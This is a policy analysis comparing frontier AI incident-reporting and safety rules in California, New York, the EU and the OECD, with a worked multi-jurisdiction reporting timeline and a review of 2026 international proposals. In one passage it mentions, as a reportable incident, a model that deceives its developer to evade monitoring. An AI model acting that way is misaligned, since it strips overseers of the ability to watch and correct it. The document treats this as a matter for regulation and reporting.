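The two state laws come closest to mutual recognition, but they only recognise federal rules, and only for reporting serious incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rules, and California will treat it as compliant to the extent that it does. If the developer breaks the federal rules, it also violates SB 53. New York's office has the same power, but developers would still have to send it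 copies of their federal reports when they file them.

These provisions do not cover frameworks, transparency reports, or the rules of other states or countries. California cannot use them to accept a report made to New York, and neither state can use them to accept one made to the AI Office. Apart from this exception, the duties in both laws are "cumulative", meaning they add to a company's other legal duties.

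New federal legislation could make the exception more useful. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would turn state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 into national rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. If Congress adopted strong enough rules on incidents without overriding the state laws, California and New York could designate the federal rules.

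Governments can also bring their rules closer together without recognising each other's filings. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in SB 53 every year, starting by 1 January 2027. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, it must consider the thresholds in international standards and align with federal definitions where that fits the law's purposes. The European Commission (2025) wrote in draft guidance on high-risk AI systems that its incident monitoring "seeks to align with the OECD framework wherever possible". This refers to the OECD's separate framework for reporting AI incidents, not the HAIP questionnaire. The guidance does not cover incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk.

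A HAIP report cannot establish compliance with SB 53, but it could help prove a violation. California forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. The ban is not limited to documents that SB 53 requires, so it appears to cover answers to the OECD. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A large developer should therefore have the same lawyers check its HAIP report and its California framework.

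### One incident, several reports

Suppose a large developer has signed the EU Code of Practice, falls under both state laws, and files HAIP reports. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it learns that an intruder has stolen the weights of its newest model and used the model to attack a hospital in Lyon. A patient died when equipment failed. The hospital has restored its systems, but the intruder is now attacking other hospitals.

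The theft led to a death, so it is a "critical safety incident" under both state laws, even though the patient died in France. Under the EU Code of Practice, the developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death, so the five-day limit applies first. If the attack had caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the limit would have been two days.

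| Deadline | Recipient | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. | A suitable authority, such as the police (California and New York) | Notice of the incident, because it poses an imminent risk of death |
| Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model |
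| Saturday 6 March | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Dates, harm and victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response, and any recommendations for the authorities |
| Tuesday 16 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | The same four items as in New York |
| At least every four weeks until the incident is resolved | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Updated information |
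| Within 60 days after it is resolved | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | A final report, including the root cause and any related patterns |
| No fixed deadline | The OECD | No separate incident report; the next HAIP report describes how the company handles incidents |

The EU's fixed deadlines come from the EU Code of Practice. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, explains that the AI Act itself requires providers to report "without undue delay". A company that had not signed the Code would therefore have no fixed deadline. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025, with fields that match the information in the Code.

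If the developer wrote only California's report and sent copies to everyone on 16 March, the report would be 12 days late in New York and 10 days late in the EU. It would also lack the chain of events and the company's response, which the AI Office requires but California does not. The EU report, sent everywhere on 6 March, would still be two days late for New York. It might also omit why the incident meets that state's definition and whether it involved internal use.

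The developer could instead write one report with all the required fields and send it to all three offices by 4 March. If it did not yet know something the AI Office wanted, it could say so, as the EU Code of Practice allows. That would save a lot of writing, but the developer would still have to file the report three times, warn an authority within the first 24 hours, and send the AI Office its later reports. It should not attach the report to its HAIP answers, which are public. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, partly because the details could put people at risk.

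With slightly different facts, the developer would not have to notify all three offices. If the intruder had stolen the weights but nobody had been hurt, the EU's five-day deadline would still apply, but the theft would not be a critical safety incident in California or New York unless it met another part of their definition. If a model instead deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside any test designed to provoke this, and the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, California and New York would require a report even if no harm followed. None of the EU's four incident deadlines would apply without some resulting harm or security breach, although the developer might have to update its Model Report.

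OpenAI handles these differences by defining incidents more broadly internally than the reporting laws do. It has separate response plans for AI safety and cybersecurity incidents, and either plan may cover incidents it has to report. When responding, it checks which laws or voluntary commitments call for a report. A developer that used only California's definition to decide what to investigate could miss a theft that the EU asks developers to report within five days.

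## The case for aligned rules and the case for separate national regimes

A developer that must report the theft of one model to three offices on three timetables has a reason to want fewer sets of rules. Governments have four broad options, each with supporters.

| Option | What changes for a frontier developer | Who has backed it |
|---|---|---|
| One harmonised standard | It meets the same requirements everywhere, or at least the same minimum | UN Secretary-General António Guterres |
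| Recognition of other rules | Compliance in one place counts in another | OpenAI, in a 2025 proposal to California |
| A shared reporting format | It publishes one comparable report, but each country's law still applies | The OECD, the G7's digital ministers, Microsoft and Salesforce |
| Separate regimes | It meets each law separately | The US government, in its dealings with international bodies; California and New York, in most parts of their laws |

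A government can combine aligned rules with separate national ones. For example, it could use the same incident form as its neighbours but set its own deadline for submitting it.

### Duplicated work and what it costs

In August 2025, while California's legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked the state to treat frontier developers as compliant with its requirements if they signed a parallel framework, such as the EU Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency. Lehane called this harmonisation, but it was one-way recognition, because he did not suggest that the EU should accept California's rules in return.

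Under the proposal, a developer that signed the EU Code of Practice would count as compliant in California even if it fell short of the code, unless the state added a condition. The federal route was even looser. Lehane's example was OpenAI's commitment to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, on evaluating capabilities that matter for national security. He mentioned no duty to publish a framework or report incidents, which are the core requirements of SB 53.

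Lehane gave two reasons besides duplication. He argued that national bodies can run tests that need secret information and security expertise, which a state cannot do. That is a good reason to leave such tests to national bodies, but SB 53 does not ask California's officials to test models. He also argued that Chinese companies would ignore state laws and benefit if their US rivals had to follow inconsistent ones. But a company that has signed the EU Code of Practice already has the more demanding obligations, and exempting it from SB 53 would reduce its work relatively little. California enacted the law the following month without the exemption.

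Published measurements of what differing frontier safety rules cost a developer are hard to find, and Lehane gave no figure. In its post about the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" and pointed to about 1,000 bills in state legislatures that year. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report for a Montreal research centre with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, cites datasets of more than 200 US laws and regulations and more than 1,400 standards related to AI. These counts are a poor guide to cost, because many bills never pass and most AI rules have nothing to do with testing frontier models for severe risks.

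A rough calculation suggests that separate regimes would cost the largest companies little relative to their revenue. If a developer needed 20 extra staff to handle them, at $400,000 each, the $8 million bill would be 1.6 per cent of revenue for a company just above SB 53's $500 million threshold, but 0.04 per cent for one with revenue of $20 billion. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, similarly expected compliance to cost a small fraction of what a frontier model costs to develop, though this was a judgement rather than a measurement.

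Staff time may matter more than money. After a theft of model weights, the few people who understand the attack have to both stop it and explain it to several authorities within days. The case for alignment is therefore stronger for incident reports than for annual frameworks, which companies have more time to write.

### Comparable reports and countries without AI laws

The OECD and Microsoft have asked for less than OpenAI did. When the OECD released its analysis of the 2025 reports, its science and technology director, Jerry Sheehan, said voluntary reporting could "reduce regulatory fragmentation" by providing common reference points. In the same release, Amanda Craig, who works on AI policy at Microsoft, said the framework could streamline reporting and help companies agree on what to expect from it, but neither she nor Sheehan asked governments to pass identical laws.

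Salesforce, which sells AI agents to businesses, called fragmentation "the real threat" in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (Goldman, 2026) and complained that jurisdictions define risk and transparency differently. These differences cause practical problems for a company with customers in many countries. If one law counts a near miss as an incident and another counts only actual harm, the company will report different totals for the same agent, even if both reports are honest.

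A shared reporting format makes comparison easier only if the questions are specific. The 2025 HAIP reports were hard to compare even though the organizations had all answered the same questions. Shared test methods would help more. If one laboratory gets dangerous instructions from a model in 3 of 200 attempts and another gets them from a rival model in 30 of 200, the second model may be more dangerous, or the second laboratory may have had better testers. Governments can agree on how to run such a test without agreeing on what a company must do about the result.

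Common rules could also protect people whose governments have no AI law, since a stolen model can be used against a hospital in any country. A government without a law or a testing institute can at least read the public reports, but they don't give it a right to see test results or be told about incidents. It would need a treaty or its own law to get that right, and staff who can interpret the information.

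### What the companies stand to gain

A company has an interest in cheaper compliance, so its complaints about fragmentation should be weighed against what it proposes instead. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique published on Substack, describes OpenAI's 2025 letter as "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning choosing the least demanding rules. The letter supports at least part of this charge. The EU's full safety documents are confidential, and a federal testing agreement does not have to produce any public ones, so under OpenAI's proposal Californians would have lost information that SB 53 now gives them.

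OpenAI's position has since changed. In August 2026 it asked California for more regulation after its own cybersecurity incidents (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It also backed four California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats, and chatbots used by children. The company wants states to build a baseline that Congress can later turn into federal law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (The Next Web, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

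Strict rules can serve a large company too. The Next Web points out that well-resourced laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company might have to build a whole department to comply. A large developer can therefore gain from weak common rules, which save it money, or from demanding ones, which cost its rivals more. A proposal is better judged by what regulators or the public would lose than by whether a large developer benefits. They would lose nothing under Craig's streamlining as long as the existing laws stay in force, but they would have lost something under the exemption OpenAI proposed in 2025.

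### The arguments for separate regimes

The case for separate regimes begins with enforcement. California can seek a penalty from a developer because its legislature passed a law and its courts can apply it, whereas the OECD can only remove an organisation from a list. An international standard that no government had made law would be about as hard to enforce as the OECD's questionnaire.

Supporters of common rules can reply that each country could enact the same standard and enforce it at home. Belfield describes a stronger version in which an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would harmonise national rules and monitor whether governments apply them. Countries without a certified regime could not import the advanced chips needed to train frontier models. He thinks this could work because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on only one to three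 companies. But the plan assumes that AI progress will keep requiring enormous amounts of computing power, and he accepts that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken it. He also expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

Separate regimes also keep decisions with people whom voters can remove. If California had accepted the EU Code of Practice as compliance and the EU had then weakened it, Californians would have lost protection without a vote in their legislature. A state can guard against this by keeping the power to withdraw recognition, or by accepting only equivalent rules, as SB 53 does for federal incident reporting. However, while voters in the EU and California have some say over frontier developers, voters in a small country that only uses their models have almost none. In Barbados in November 2026, during a UN-backed call for common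 rules, Prime Minister Mia Mottley still said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

While nobody knows which rules work, governments can learn from having different ones. Faveri and colleagues favour interoperability, but they concede that a government that writes distinct rules may improve on existing ones, even as it adds to the confusion, and that copying existing rules makes them harder to change. New York, for example, requires incident reports much sooner than California does. After a few years, officials could compare whether the early reports helped anyone respond or had too little detail to be useful.

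Governments could learn from each other's rules only if their offices recorded incidents in similar ways and shared what they learned, so this argument for separate laws also supports a common reporting format. There may be few serious incidents to learn from. And if one government's lax rule allows a dangerous model to be released, people in other countries bear some of the harm.

Critics also fear that a common standard would be only as strict as the least willing government would accept. In a 2020 paper on centralising AI governance, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp warned that it is difficult to win wide participation and keep rules stringent at the same time. The G7 gave a small example in 2023 when it softened the Code's item on technical standards.

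Guterres has used the same fear to argue the opposite. In September 2026 he warned against a race to the bottom on safety between rival countries, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A government that sets strict rules alone may lose investment to a country with laxer ones. Both dangers are real, and a common minimum standard would reduce much of both, as long as governments can still go further. A standard that forbids stricter national rules would be much riskier.

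Aligned rules would also spread any mistake to every country at once. The EU's computing threshold, for example, is lower than the one in California and New York. If all three had chosen the higher figure and it proved too high, a dangerous model just below it could have fallen outside all their rules. The EU's current rules would probably still cover that model. Governments with a common threshold could correct the mistake in one step, but only if they had already agreed on a quick way to revise it. Cihon, Maas and Kemp worried that a central institution would be slow and brittle.

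### When one strict law spreads by itself

Governments may end up with similar rules without negotiating them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for cases in which companies follow EU rules worldwide because the European market is too valuable to leave and making separate versions of a product costs too much. Other governments sometimes then copy the EU rules.

The 2025 HAIP reports contain some evidence of this. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the OECD's analysis of 20 of them found an emphasis on EU legislation as an influence on how organisations govern AI. Companies filed most of these reports in April 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began that August, so at least some companies were taking account of EU law early.

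That is still weak evidence that EU rules have become a world standard. A company that expects to sell in Europe has to prepare for European law, and it may report doing so without changing anything for users in Japan or Brazil. The term "EU legislation" also includes more than the rules for frontier models. A better test would be whether a company applies an EU safety requirement to a model or customer that EU law does not cover.

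How far EU rules spread to other countries probably depends on what they require. A developer that trains a model to refuse help with pathogens will usually keep that training in every market, because a second model would be expensive. Testing spreads for the same reason. But a company can send a confidential report to the EU's AI Office without sharing it with other governments, and it can release a model later in Europe than in the United States. EU rules may therefore improve the safety of models abroad without giving foreign regulators more power or information.

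OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows the influence of both California and EU rules. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that OpenAI described its risk protocols in terms of California's law and had signed the EU Code of Practice the previous summer. The framework also covers manipulation, as the EU requires, so readers in California learn a little more than state law requires.

New York's use of California's definitions is a clearer case of copying, and it required no treaty or formal recognition. The disadvantage of copying is that a place adopts choices, including mistaken ones, that its own voters and officials had no part in making.

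### What governments have done since 2025

The US government has opposed global rules most openly. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. That position favours separate regimes, at least between countries. A year later, President Trump convened a group of technology executives, who signed an agreement "focused mainly on self-regulation", according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The agreement did not bring US law closer to the EU's.

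The G7 has worked mainly on shared reporting. On 29 May, under the French presidency, the G7 digital ministers (2026) praised the revised reporting framework and planned talks on making risk assessment frameworks easier to compare, but they did not propose a common law.

At the leaders' summit in Evian in June, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards, while OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum for testing, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). The coalition would favour harmonisation among allies, largely on American terms. Altman's forum would help governments use the same test results under different laws. The summit produced no binding commitments on either proposal, but the leaders promised closer coordination and discussed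 a scheme to give "trusted partners" outside the United States access to advanced US models, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026). If Washington attached safety conditions to that access, it could spread its own requirements without a treaty.

By autumn the ministers' language was somewhat stronger. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in September that he had spoken to his counterparts about setting up an organisation for AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The chair's statement from the G7 ministers' meeting on 20 October called for a coordinated and convergent approach to identifying risks and sharing information about incidents. 春夏冬 reported that a new high-level group was only one option, and that the ministers preferred to build on existing work, including the reporting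 framework and the main standards bodies. He also saw an advantage for Japan in building on existing work, because a new institution would reopen the question of who designs and leads it. Governments, like companies, may prefer arrangements they already know how to run. For now, the G7's choice favours interoperability.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Signatories promised a "common framework", building on existing ones, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to work towards a shared way of classifying incidents, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Developers, however, would follow safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized". The word "recognized" allows a country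 to accept another's standard but does not require it to. The declaration therefore favours shared evidence and reporting alongside national laws.

Six countries signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Dutch government's copy adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. This may explain the extra governments but not the missing company. Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions. CeSIA, the French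 group that had compared the OECD's questions with EU rules, said the declaration was too weak. Like the Code, the declaration sets no common limit on risk.

At the close of the Barbados summit on 23 November, Guterres urged governments to create a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that cooperation meant "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

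This favours harmonisation, though the EU or California could still require more than the baseline. Guterres cannot impose the baseline, so member states would have to agree on the text and apply it to their own companies. The United States, where Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are based, had rejected global governance of AI only 14 months earlier.
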